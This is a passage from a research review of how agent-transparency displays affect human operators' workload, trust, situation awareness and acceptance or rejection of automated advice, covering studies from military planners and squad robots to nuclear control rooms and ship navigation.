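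*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, identified 38 tools for measuring awareness and found little evidence that most of them are sound. Probes such as SAGAT had the most support, but there were concerns about their practicality. SAGAT is the better choice for a simulated trial. However, awareness scores are only moderately related to performance, so they can't replace the count of decisions.

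### Measuring workload and time

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also choose which factor in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. Each rating is then weighted by how often the operator chose that factor. Many researchers skip the pairs and take an unweighted average of the ratings.

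Operators fill in the NASA-TLX questionnaire after a block of work, so their ratings can miss a few overloaded seconds in ten comfortable minutes. In Vogl and colleagues' study, the two displays produced different scores for multitasking and for monitoring warning lights, but the NASA-TLX ratings did not differ. The subscales can also measure something other than what their names suggest. In one experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, a more talkative robot raised workload ratings mainly on the "physical" subscale, and the researchers thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort. Asking for a single rating after every mission, as Tatasciore and colleagues did in their second experiment, at least ties each rating to a particular decision.

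Eye tracking avoids self-report, but the tester has to interpret the eye movements. Longer fixations on a panel may mean that the operator is under strain, or is reading the panel carefully, as the designer intended. Vogl and colleagues treated frequent looks back at two of the tasks as a sign of good awareness, and time spent looking at those tasks while they were automated as a sign of a lack of trust. Both interpretations are plausible, but the automation was only 80 to 85% reliable, so checking on it was also good practice.

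Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, and adding a panel changes the screen's brightness. Vogl and colleagues accounted for this by recording each aviator's pupils at rest with both versions of the display.

Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a faster decision may mean either that the display made checking easier or that the operator stopped checking. A slower decision may at least show that people read the new information, which is how *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* uses the measure. Tatasciore and colleagues time only correct decisions. Splitting these into correct acceptances and correct rejections would be more informative. If operators accept good advice faster but take as long as before to reject bad advice, the display is probably saving them effort on good advice without making them check bad advice less carefully.

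### Why higher trust is not success

On trust questionnaires, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I believe the Recommender is a competent performer". Because some people trust machines more than others to begin with, Vogl and colleagues measured each aviator's general attitude to automation beforehand and adjusted the later trust scores for it.

Since a transparent interface should lower trust in an unreliable agent, the tester needs at least two agents, one reliable and one not, and should compare the gap between their trust ratings. Suppose people rate the reliable agent 4.0 out of 5 and the unreliable one 3.8 with the opaque display, and 4.3 and 2.9 with the transparent one. Average trust has fallen from 3.9 to 3.6, but the gap has grown from 0.2 to 1.4, so people can now tell the two agents apart. If the ratings had risen to 4.5 and 4.4 instead, an evaluator who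 looked only at average trust would have called the display a success, even though it had only made both agents more convincing.

Trust ratings can also be higher for a display that leads to worse performance. Daronnat and colleagues asked players to rate the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 7. When they played without the aiming agent, people who saw lines linking the targets in the order the agent would take them gave an average rating of 4.05, while those who saw priority numbers gave 3.72. Compared with playing unaided, the combined score for hitting threats and sparing harmless missiles fell by 0.08 with the lines and rose by 0.05 with the numbers.

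The reverse can also happen. In *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design*, Schmitt, Roth and colleagues tested a mission planner from the same research group as the helicopter study. Awareness and performance were better with the transparent design, but the experiment could not confirm any change in trust. A team that judged the planner by its trust ratings might have rejected a good interface.

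### A checklist for other people's evaluations

1. **Role.** Did participants make the decisions that the real operator will make, or did they only watch?
2. **Wrong advice.** How often was the agent wrong, and how many errors did each person see with each version? With ten or fewer, "no difference in correct rejections" is weak evidence that nothing changed.
3. **A fair chance.** Could someone using the less transparent version have found the errors at all? If not, the study may show only that people can't use information they don't have.
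4. **Other differences.** Did the transparent version also have a new layout, extra controls or more time?
5. **Levels.** If the researchers credit a particular SAT level, did they test it apart from the others, or only on top of them?
6. **Decisions.** Are hits and correct rejections reported separately? If there is only an accuracy figure, compare it with the score for accepting everything.
7. **Awareness.** Did the questions have right answers, and did the transparent display simply print those answers?
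8. **Trust.** Did trust follow the agent's reliability, or did it just go up?
9. **Participants.** Were they students or people who do the job, and had they stopped improving before the comparison began?
10. **Number of measures.** Did the researchers choose their main outcome in advance? With 20 unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold, one will look significant by chance on average. Vogl and colleagues had 27 and corrected for this, but many smaller studies do not say whether they did.

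## What experiments found when people accept or reject an agent's advice

In many tests of the SAT model, an agent recommends a plan and the participant either accepts it or picks an alternative. More information about the agent has fairly consistently led people to accept good advice more often, but its effect on how often they reject bad advice varies across experiments.

### The IMPACT planner

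Mercado and colleagues ran the first of the two IMPACT experiments with college students, who defended a base using six unmanned vehicles, two each for air, land and water. Before each mission, participants received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant to the decision. The agent then offered its preferred plan, A, and a backup, B. In three out of eight missions, plan A was wrong because the agent lacked information available to the participant, such as a change in what the commander wanted.

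Every participant used three displays. The basic one showed only the plan, another added the agent's reasons, and the fullest also showed what the agent was uncertain about. The percentages below are averages from Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are calculated from those averages, so they are approximate.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
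|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | −0.2 |

Someone who accepted every plan would have been right 62.5% of the time. Participants were right on about 68% of missions with the basic display, 80% when it also showed the agent's reasons, and 86% when it showed both reasons and uncertainty. The fuller displays did not lengthen decision times or increase reported workload. Participants also trusted the agent's ability to suggest and make decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one.

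Showing the agent's reasons helped people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Adding uncertainty raised acceptance of correct advice by only 2 points, which was not significant, but it raised rejection of wrong advice by 14 points. That second increase is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a transparent display can help people catch an agent's mistakes. It is a little surprising, because the agent's warnings were so vague. Bhaskara thinks the uncertainty encouraged people to question the advice. But if people had simply become more sceptical, they would also have rejected more correct advice, and they did not. Perhaps the vague warnings helped because they sent people back to the intelligence messages, which contained the information the agent was missing.

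Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the experiment with the redesigned display. Participants again performed best with the most information and reported no significant increase in workload. But this time they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Stowers and colleagues consider the delay a minor drawback, though it could matter more for an operator who has only a few seconds to respond.

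Published accounts of this experiment differ on what the displays contained. In the 2020 article's summary, the least transparent display showed only basic information, the second added reasons, and the third also added uncertainty. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), all three displays included reasons, the second added projections, and the third also added uncertainty. If the 2018 description is right, every participant saw reasons, so the improvement came from Level 3 information. If the 2020 summary is right, reasons may account for much of the improvement. A designer deciding whether forecasts are worth the screen space would first need to find out which account is correct.

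The version with uncertainty helped participants most, but according to Bhaskara, an early report of the follow-up showed that they gave it the lowest usability ratings. The report did not include the statistics needed to tell whether the difference was significant.

### RoboLeader and the age of the fog report

In two experiments by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of manned and unmanned vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from command, some of which were for other units. From time to time, the RoboLeader agent recommended a different route. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and the time of the report. To study complacency, the researchers looked at whether participants accepted wrong recommendations.

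In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but none about the proposed one. Those who saw the agent's reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. A third group saw the reason and the time of the report. Most of the improvement disappeared in this group, which did not differ significantly from the group that saw no reason. The three groups rejected correct recommendations about equally often.

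The main evidence for giving a reason is that people who saw one accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When the researchers combined correct acceptances with correct rejections, the group that saw the reason did only marginally better than the group that did not, and no better than the group that also saw the time.

Participants who saw only the reason gave RoboLeader the lowest trust and usability ratings of the three groups, although not all of the differences in trust were significant. They were also the least complacent.

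In the 2018 paper, Chen's group attributes the timestamp's effect to its ambiguity. Bhaskara instead suggests that too much information can leave operators out of the loop and more complacent.

Ambiguity seems a better explanation than overload. The IMPACT displays added far more information than a timestamp without making decisions worse. Overloaded people should also have taken longer or reported more effort, but RoboLeader's messages had no significant effect on response time or workload ratings. Overload remains possible, because these participants had several other tasks and the questionnaires may have missed some of the strain. The timestamp may also have made the message seem based on better information, which would fit the higher trust ratings.

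Another experiment could separate these explanations by replacing the timestamp with an equally short statement of what it implied. If people still accepted as much wrong advice, the timestamp's ambiguity would not be the cause.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reason now had little overall effect on complacency, but people who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others only when they were given a reason, whether or not it included the time. The 2018 paper again attributes this to the ambiguous timestamp, but that cannot be the whole explanation because the gap also appeared in the group whose reason had no timestamp.

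More likely, participants who could compare the routes themselves had less need of RoboLeader's reason, and some may have accepted a plausible reason instead of comparing the routes. The experiments differed in how much people knew about the routes, so they also suggest that a reason helps most when the operator has no other way to judge the advice. This is a problem for designers, because such an operator cannot judge the reason either.

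### The Western Australian experiments

The University of Western Australia group has tested transparency more often than anyone else, using the vehicle-selection task that the quarry example came from. When the agent in that task, the Recommender, is wrong, its explanation is wrong too, and the participant has to find the fault in it. IMPACT's explanations, by contrast, were always accurate, but the agent lacked a fact.

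The results of an early experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) conflicted with the SAT model. As Tatasciore and colleagues summarise it, more transparency made people more inclined to agree with the agent, less likely to reject its wrong advice, and worse overall at telling good advice from bad. Loft and colleagues (2023) then varied how much of a cash bonus participants would lose for a wrong choice. When they could lose more, participants checked the advice more and rejected more of the wrong recommendations.

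Later experiments found more benefit from transparency. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) gave people other tasks to do at the same time, and Tatasciore and Loft (2024) put them under time pressure. In both experiments, people with the fuller display were better at telling good advice from bad, mostly because they accepted more of the good advice. They were also more inclined to agree with the agent. But transparency did not protect them from the effects of the extra tasks or the time pressure. For an operator who performs badly under time pressure, a fuller display should therefore help somewhat but not make up for the lost time.

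In their 2024 study of confidence labels, Tatasciore and colleagues also compared low and high transparency. Each of the 131 participants completed 100 missions with each display and had up to 25 seconds per mission. The agent was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, participants accepted more correct advice, decided faster, and rated their workload lower and their trust higher, but they did not reject more wrong advice. Because each participant saw 25 wrong recommendations per display, the experiment had a reasonable chance of detecting any sizeable improvement.

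#### When the agent is more or less reliable

Gegoff and colleagues asked whether transparency could keep people from rejecting too much advice from a poor agent and accepting too much from a good one. They divided 193 people into four groups. The agent gave accurate information and the right recommendation on either 65% or 90% of 120 missions, and the display either showed or omitted which conditions the agent had counted. On each mission, participants had up to a minute to choose a vehicle and say whether the agent's information was accurate.

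The fuller display raised the average hit rate from .88 to .94 and cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Hit rates were lower for the 65% reliable agent than for the 90% reliable agent with the less transparent display, but not with the fuller one. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the disuse of a less reliable agent.

The researchers counted a hit only if the participant accepted the right plan and also judged the agent's information correctly. Someone who accepted the right plan but overlooked a harmless error in the display did not score a hit. The fuller display may therefore have improved people's understanding of the advice as well as, or instead of, their willingness to accept it.

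Transparency did not stop people from accepting wrong advice from the more reliable agent. Among people with the fuller display, those whose agent was 65% reliable rejected 76% of its wrong advice, while those whose agent was 90% reliable rejected only 65%. This difference is plausible but uncertain, because each person with the 90% reliable agent saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, and the overall test for an interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant.

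The same results could also mean that the fuller display helped people reject advice from the agent that failed often, without clearly harming those who had the 90% agent. People with the 90% agent rejected about as much wrong advice with the fuller display (65%) as with the less transparent one (67%). Helping people with the less reliable agent would fit the IMPACT result, where the agent was wrong in more than a third of missions, so people had good reason to keep checking.

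#### Explanations without recommendations

If people trust recommendations too readily, a designer could show them the agent's calculations and leave out the recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* tested this with 142 students, who each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no additional information, another saw the agent's final scores, and a third saw the scores and the conditions behind them. The recommendations were right on 82.5% of missions.

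People chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without, and they decided faster with recommendations. The additional information made people significantly more accurate when there was a recommendation, but not when there was none. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* therefore concludes that the information helped only alongside recommendations. But a significant effect in only one condition does not establish that the conditions differ, and the direct test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.28). The experiment supports keeping recommendations more strongly than it supports the claim that explanations need them.

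After each mission, participants also had to say whether the agent's information was accurate. It contained an error on roughly a third of the missions. Participants were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them, a statistically significant but tiny difference. So people can find errors in an explanation, at least when asked about errors after every mission.

Many of the errors were harmless, so participants who found one still had to work out whether it changed the best choice. The displays gave a score for each criterion but no weighted total to help with this. When people in this series accepted wrong advice, they may sometimes have noticed the error but judged it too small to matter. A tipping point like the 40-minute figure in the quarry display might help, but these experiments did not include one.

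### Letting operators choose how much to see

People pay more attention to information they expect to be valuable. Tatasciore and colleagues reasoned in 2025 that operators who ask for an explanation might read it more carefully than operators who always have one on the screen. They tested this in two experiments with an agent that was right 80% of the time.

The first experiment involved 73 undergraduates and 150 missions. The computer randomly assigned low or high transparency in one block of 100 missions, and participants chose the level themselves in another block of 50. Before each mission, they had six seconds to study the map and the weights without the advice, and then rated how difficult the mission looked. They then chose a display, or confirmed the assigned one, and had up to 24 seconds to decide. The researchers also labelled each mission high or low risk, and participants lost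 more of their bonus for mistakes on high-risk missions.

Participants chose high transparency on only 39% of missions, although it carried no penalty and appeared at once. Twelve people never chose it, four always did, and the other 57 chose it on some missions. They tended to choose it for missions they had rated as harder, which averaged 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the rest. They chose it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference.

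| | Low transparency | High transparency | Own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hit rate) | .88 | .92 | .91 |
| Bias (c) | −.30 | −.48 | −.42 |

The rise from .88 to .92 means that people accepted between one and two more of the 40 correct recommendations per condition. They also became more inclined to agree with the agent. They rejected wrong advice most often with low transparency and least often with high transparency, but the differences were not statistically significant. People were no better at telling good advice from bad with high transparency, whether they had chosen it or not. They also rated the workload higher after the block in which they chose the transparency level, even though it was half as long.

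Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the six-second preview and the random mixing of displays had weakened the usual benefit of transparency. For the second experiment, they removed the preview and the risk labels. Each of 88 new participants completed separate blocks of 50 missions with low transparency, high transparency and a free choice. In the free-choice block, each mission began with the simpler display, and participants could click for more at any point during the 30-second mission.

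Participants chose high transparency on 43% of missions, with 21 people never choosing it and 12 always choosing it. Hit rates were again higher with high transparency than with low, and correct decisions were faster. Transparency again did not change how often people rejected wrong advice. The overall test for differences in sensitivity was not quite significant (p = 0.07), although a direct comparison favoured high transparency over low. Letting people choose did not make them more accurate than always giving them the fuller display. Its only clear advantage was that people trusted the agent slightly more than with low transparency, and higher trust alone is a poor reason to adopt it.

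One explanation Tatasciore and colleagues offer is that people avoid mental effort and do not always know when they need help. A simpler problem is that participants asked for explanations when a mission looked difficult, which did not necessarily mean the agent had made a mistake. In the first experiment, they had to choose whether to ask before they saw the recommendation, so they could not have reacted to anything odd about it.

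The experiments cannot show whether asking for more information improved people's decisions, because people asked mainly on harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway. For the same reason, the researchers hesitate to say that people asked too rarely. In an earlier study by Vered and colleagues (2020), people who could request information as they needed it did so on 68% of trials. They were about as accurate as people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, but they decided faster and reported more trust. However, that study compared requesting explanations with a slow way of delivering them, not with an explanation that is always visible, which avoids both the delay and the need to ask.

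### The pooled results

Tatasciore and colleagues ran two experiments whose results only partly matched their earlier work. They then combined these results with those of four previous studies that had compared low and high transparency in the same or a very similar task. Their random-effects model allowed the true effect to differ between experiments and gave more weight to more precise results.

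On average, high transparency had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect of high transparency |
|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | More often |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No reliable change |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Higher |
| Bias (c) | More inclined to agree |
| Time for correct decisions | Shorter |
| Workload ratings | Lower |
| Trust and usability ratings | Higher |

Not every experiment contributes to every row. For example, the study of time pressure could not contribute to decision time because the researchers had manipulated decision time. The pool also appears to leave out the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues. Tatasciore and colleagues report that all four of the earlier studies found higher sensitivity with transparency, whereas Bhaskara's found lower. There may be a good reason for the omission, such as a difference in the task or display, but including the experiment would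 presumably have made the average benefit smaller and less certain.

The tendency to agree does not seem limited to this laboratory. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency also increased people's dependence on automation.

### Does this count as calibrating trust?

The Western Australian results support only the part of Chen and colleagues' account of calibration that concerns using an agent when it is right. Sensitivity rose because people accepted more good advice without reliably accepting more bad advice. But the results give no reason to expect that an operator who switches to the fuller display will catch more of the agent's mistakes.

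The trust ratings also provide little support for the idea that transparency calibrates trust. In the pooled analysis, people trusted the agent more with high transparency, although it was exactly as reliable as before. This would be better calibration only if they had trusted it too little to begin with. Gegoff and colleagues tested calibration more directly by comparing a 90% reliable agent with a 65% reliable one. People rated their trust in these agents at 3.14 and 2.30 out of 5, respectively, and the fuller display did not significantly change this gap. Participants saw after every mission whether the agent had been right, so they could learn how reliable it was without the fuller display. Operators outside the laboratory rarely get such prompt feedback, so transparency might do more for their trust, but the experiments do not show this.

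Agreeing with the agent more often can be an improvement, depending on how harmful each kind of mistake is. An operator with a d′ of 2, roughly what people achieve in this task, should have a c of about −0.69 if the agent is right 80% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. People in the first 2025 experiment agreed less than that, so the move from −.30 to −.48 brought them closer to the ideal. If accepting wrong advice is four times as harmful, the ideal c is 0, as in the earlier example, and the same move took them further from it. The fuller display is therefore probably an improvement for an operator choosing between two adequate search vehicles, but the same evidence is much less reassuring when the operator is approving a strike.

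The researchers' main explanation for why greater transparency did not improve the rejection of wrong advice is that people do not examine the extra information closely enough. According to theories of how people monitor machines, they check a source when they expect it to be worth the effort, which seems less likely when the agent is usually right. The faster decisions and lower workload fit this account, but they would also fit if people checked just as well with less effort. A participant with low transparency has to work out the scores from the map, which sometimes exposes a mistake, while one with high transparency can compare the agent's scores with the map. If both methods catch about the same share of errors, the fuller display will save time without improving the rejection of wrong advice.

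The Western Australian group has repeatedly called for eye tracking, or for displays that keep each item covered until the participant uncovers it, to find out whether people fail to look at the information or look and still miss the errors. If people are not looking, higher stakes or a required check might help, although the evidence on stakes is mixed. Loft and colleagues found that a larger potential loss improved the rejection of wrong advice, but the same kind of incentive showed no effect in the first 2025 experiment. If people are looking and still miss the errors, the display needs to make a mismatch between the agent's calculation and the map easier to see.

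## What experiments found when people monitor or supervise an agent

Once the quarry operator has sent the drone, they have to notice any problem without being prompted and decide whether to take over. A gust may push the drone off its route in the first minute, or it may fly for half an hour without trouble. Researchers have no hits or correct rejections to count, so they mostly test how well people understand the agent and, less often, how quickly they catch a fault.

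Maier, Silva-Löbling and colleagues simulated a coastal trading vessel in the Baltic Sea and paused the simulation several times to test what the helmsman knew. Helmsmen knew less when the autopilot was steering than when they steered themselves. They also knew less when their workload was high, and the two effects were additive. Their ability to predict what would happen next declined most, which is the kind of awareness that SAT Level 3 supports.

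An operator who is judging a proposal reads the agent's reasons as part of the job. A supervisor also has to watch something else, such as a street, the sea or a reactor, and must look away from it to read the agent's display. A display can therefore help supervisors understand the agent but make them worse at supervising.

### The squad robot

The Army's researchers tested the squad robot's display in three experiments. In the first, Boyce and colleagues divided 45 students into three groups of 15. The students watched an icon of the robot move across a map and answered questions about it. One group saw only the robot's current condition, the second also saw hazardous or favourable zones, and the third also saw the robot's projected condition and how uncertain the information was.

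The three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the questions that Boyce's team compared across all of them. A combined test of these questions was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but follow-up comparisons found no reliable difference between any two groups. The team left out questions about hazards as unfair, because the first group's display didn't show hazards. That group did far worse on those questions, scoring 31% when asked why the robot's resources had dropped, against 86% and 79% for the other two.

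The experiment was also a poor test of projections, because none of the eight questions asked about the future. Participants in the third group seem to have noticed this. When asked which parts of the display they found useful, 12 of the 15 named the icon for the robot's current condition and none named the icon for its predicted condition.

The results for trust look more interesting at first. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after watching the robot, with these average scores:

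| Display | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Current condition | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Condition and zones | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Condition, zones, projections and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 |

Trust rose only in the middle group, and the groups' changes in trust differed by a barely significant amount overall (p = 0.045). But the third group started with higher trust and finished with almost the same score as the middle group. Pairwise comparisons showed no reliable differences, and a second trust questionnaire did not show the same pattern (p = 0.68). Boyce and colleagues conclude that easy-to-understand displays increased trust, but they also admit that with groups this small the study works better as a pilot, which is the safer judgement.

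Participants in this experiment had none of the long quiet stretches that make supervision difficult. They answered 144 questions in a two-hour session that included 45 minutes of training, so they faced roughly two or more questions a minute and had good reason to keep watching for the next one.

*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) used a more demanding task, in which 60 participants monitored the robot while also looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each participant used four versions of the "at a glance" display. The first showed basic information, and the others added, in turn, the robot's main motivator, its predictions, and its uncertainty.

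*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that participants understood the robot's reasoning better with all three SAT levels than with Levels 1 and 2, and predicted its future state better than with either simpler display. They also trusted the robot more. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement, and participants' awareness of basic facts about the robot did not change.

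The better predictions are not surprising, since participants could read the robot's own predictions off the fuller display. The improvement in comprehension is more informative because the Level 2 display already showed the robot's motivator. Perhaps people understood why the robot was saving time only once they saw how much time it expected to lose, because that forecast was part of its reason, as in the quarry example.

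These effects were fairly small. The statistic η² gives the share of the variation in scores that goes with the difference between displays. Chen's group gives values of .061 and .066 for awareness and .097 for trust, or about 6 to 7% and 10% of the variation. (Their sentence about comprehension contains both awareness values, and the second probably belongs to prediction, but they are too close for this to matter. Skraaning and colleagues print the awareness range as 0.6–0.7 while calling it small, so they have presumably misplaced the decimal point.)

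Participants did not rate their workload higher with the fuller displays. However, van de Merwe and colleagues describe a squad-robot experiment with the same kinds of added information, in which eye tracking showed that people's gaze rested longer on the display as transparency increased. They count this as a rise in mental workload. Even if people were only reading carefully, they had less time to look for threats.

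*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) also tested four displays. Trust and awareness were best when the display included predictions, and workload did not change. This paper and the 2017 one probably describe the same experiment, so treating one as a replication of the other would overstate the evidence. Skraaning and colleagues attribute almost the same effect sizes to the 2016 paper as Chen's group attributes to the 2017 one, and the Army counts only three studies in the project.

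Showing uncertainty did not help the squad robot's observers, but in the first IMPACT experiment it helped people reject the agent's bad plans. The IMPACT participants had a decision to make and intelligence messages to check. The robot's observers could not act on knowing that a hazard's position was uncertain, because they could not reroute the robot or go and look.

### When the robot makes mistakes

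In the third experiment, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, had participants watch a simulated squad cross a training area while also looking for targets. They varied whether the robot made errors and whether it explained its logic in depth. Neither affected how well participants detected targets, their reported workload, or their situation awareness.

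According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), the robot always explained its actions, the reasons for them and the outcome it expected. The in-depth version added the underlying logic. We can conclude that adding this logic did not help, but not that transparency was useless, because the experiment had no opaque display for comparison.

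The robot's errors mattered much more than in-depth explanations did. Participants who had seen an error rated the robot as less reliable afterwards, even if it made no more errors. Their ratings recovered slowly, but their confidence in those ratings stayed low for the rest of the experiment. They also found the unreliable robot less likeable, intelligent and safe. In-depth explanations raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information, and this effect is so narrow that it may be due to chance.

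It is sensible to trust a robot somewhat less after it makes an error. An explanation could help an observer decide how much less, for example by showing that the robot had misread one unusual event and would handle ordinary ones correctly. The in-depth explanations don't seem to have done this. But observers could also easily recognise the errors without a display, because the simulated soldiers always responded correctly and the robot visibly did something else. A supervisor needs the display most when the robot has misunderstood the situation but has not yet acted. Target detection and trust ratings don't measure whether the display warned of such misunderstandings before the robot acted.

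### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews were professional operators and had to supervise a whole plant, so the experiments are much closer to real supervision than the squad-robot studies.

The first two experiments concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, protections and interlocks. An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds, such as keeping a pump off until a valve is open. Normally this automation works out of sight, so an operator may see that the pump won't start but not why. The transparent versions showed what the automation was doing. In the third experiment, an agent took over the plant's procedures and carried out a cold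 start-up while the crew watched and stood ready to intervene.

The following comparison draws on the account by van de Merwe and colleagues.

| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' job | Run the plant and respond to faults | Watch the agent run the plant and intervene if necessary |
| Where the information appeared | Beside the components on the plant displays, on some dedicated displays, and in verbal messages | On two additional displays showing the agent's current step, alerts, planned actions and history |
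| Response to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Awareness | No change in the first, better in the second | No change |
| Workload | Lower | No change |

Operators' awareness did not improve in the first component-level experiment, where the system told them what had failed but not why. It improved in the second when verbal messages included the cause. This supports giving reasons, although the faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence than the awareness scores, which came from SART, a self-rating questionnaire.

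In the third experiment, operators with the transparent displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often than operators who had to work out the plant's state from its temperatures, pressures and other readings.

#### Why the third experiment failed

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the process and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention. This fits the drop in checking, and also the unchanged workload ratings, since an operator can look at a different screen without working harder.

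Separate screens are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the component-level experiments also used some dedicated displays and operators still benefited. If the screens' location was part of the problem, designers can fix it by showing the agent's activity beside the valves and pumps it is operating, so that operators see the plant while they watch the agent.

Operators may instead have found the displays reassuring. A list showing the agent completing steps in the right order looks like evidence that all is well, even if a temperature is drifting somewhere the agent does not monitor. Reassured operators would check less, as distracted ones would. Eye tracking could help tell them apart, because distracted operators would spend their time on the agent's displays, while reassured ones might not look closely at anything.

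Skraaning and Jamieson emphasise the kind of automation. They think transparency compensates for hidden influences on individual components, and advise caution about extending it to agents. A controller does one small job, so a symbol beside it can show nearly everything the operator needs. An agent that carries out procedures makes a long series of decisions, and a log of them takes time to follow. But the operators' role also changed. Crews in the first two experiments ran the plant themselves and could use the information at once, while crews in the third mostly watched. The comparison can't show whether the agent or the passive role was responsible.

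Two studies of drone supervision suggest that an active role helps. As van de Merwe and colleagues describe them, participants monitored several drones, steered them away from hazards and searched for items of interest. The transparent drones displayed their flight paths or sent messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Awareness improved and workload fell, with some evidence of quicker evasive manoeuvres and more successful searches. Supervisors who receive such a message know which part of the job is now theirs, and don't have to work out from a history of completed steps whether they have anything to do.

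An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same agent and varying where the information appears and what role the operator has. Until someone runs it, a designer who adds an agent display to a control room should test whether operators still notice faults in the plant, because a test of how well they understand the agent would not reveal a decline in fault detection.

#### What the 2020 report adds

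Skraaning and colleagues' 2020 report for Idaho National Laboratory cites a 2009 control-room experiment, apparently the third one, as a demonstration that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. The operators reported no extra work, so "distract" describes the results better than "overload". The agent and its displays were about ten years old when the results appeared in a journal, and the agent carried out plant procedures. A newer agent that makes its own plans could be harder to follow, or could have a much better display.

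The report also distinguishes three levels of understanding that a designer might aim for. Full comprehension means operators know how the automation works internally, while minimal comprehension means the automation stays invisible to them. In between, "attainable comprehension" gives operators a simplified rationale that lets them justify and trust the decisions of an otherwise opaque system. Skraaning and colleagues think the nuclear industry may need to develop this middle option for smarter automation. For the start-up agent, it might mean replacing the activity log with a line about what the agent is waiting for and which reading would show that something had gone wrong, though nobody has tested whether that would have helped the crews.

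### Ship navigation

Companies that plan to run ships without a crew expect people on shore to supervise the ships. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes operators who monitor and assist a ship from a remote-control position and take over when necessary. These operators have to judge whether the ship has detected the other vessels and will avoid them properly.

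Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested a display for this job with 34 navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024). According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they need to avoid collisions, then developed the display in workshops with five. Few other displays in this section had as much input from their intended users.

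The navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. They used displays with four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. With more transparency, the navigators had better awareness and no higher workload. The dissertation also lists an effect on task performance. The effect described in the article's summary is that navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning.

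Complex traffic reduced navigators' awareness, increased their workload and slowed their comprehension at every level of transparency. The exception was that navigators with more transparent displays still understood the system's reasoning well. Some improvement was likely, because those displays showed the reasoning the researchers asked about. But displays are also most crowded in complex traffic, so it is encouraging that navigators could still make sense of them.

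The delay could matter at sea, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care in time-critical applications. A sensible layout would show the reasons but let the navigator read the planned manoeuvre without having to read them.

The ship results look much better than those from the third nuclear experiment, although professionals took part in both. One difference is that the navigators' task was to interpret the system, so reading about the agent could not distract them from it, whereas the nuclear crews had a plant to watch. A remote operator who also has to follow radio traffic or several other ships would be in a situation more like that of the nuclear crews. The ship experiment therefore shows that navigators can understand a transparent collision-avoidance system, but not that they would notice its mistakes after hours of uneventful sailing.

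### The Boeing 737 MAX

Laboratory experiments can't reproduce months of reliable service followed by a sudden failure. The two 737 MAX crashes, in which false sensor readings triggered Boeing's hidden MCAS software, are a real case of such a failure. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (2022), by researchers at the institutions that produced the 2020 report, calls the accidents "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency" and notes that the research literature had lacked such operational experience.

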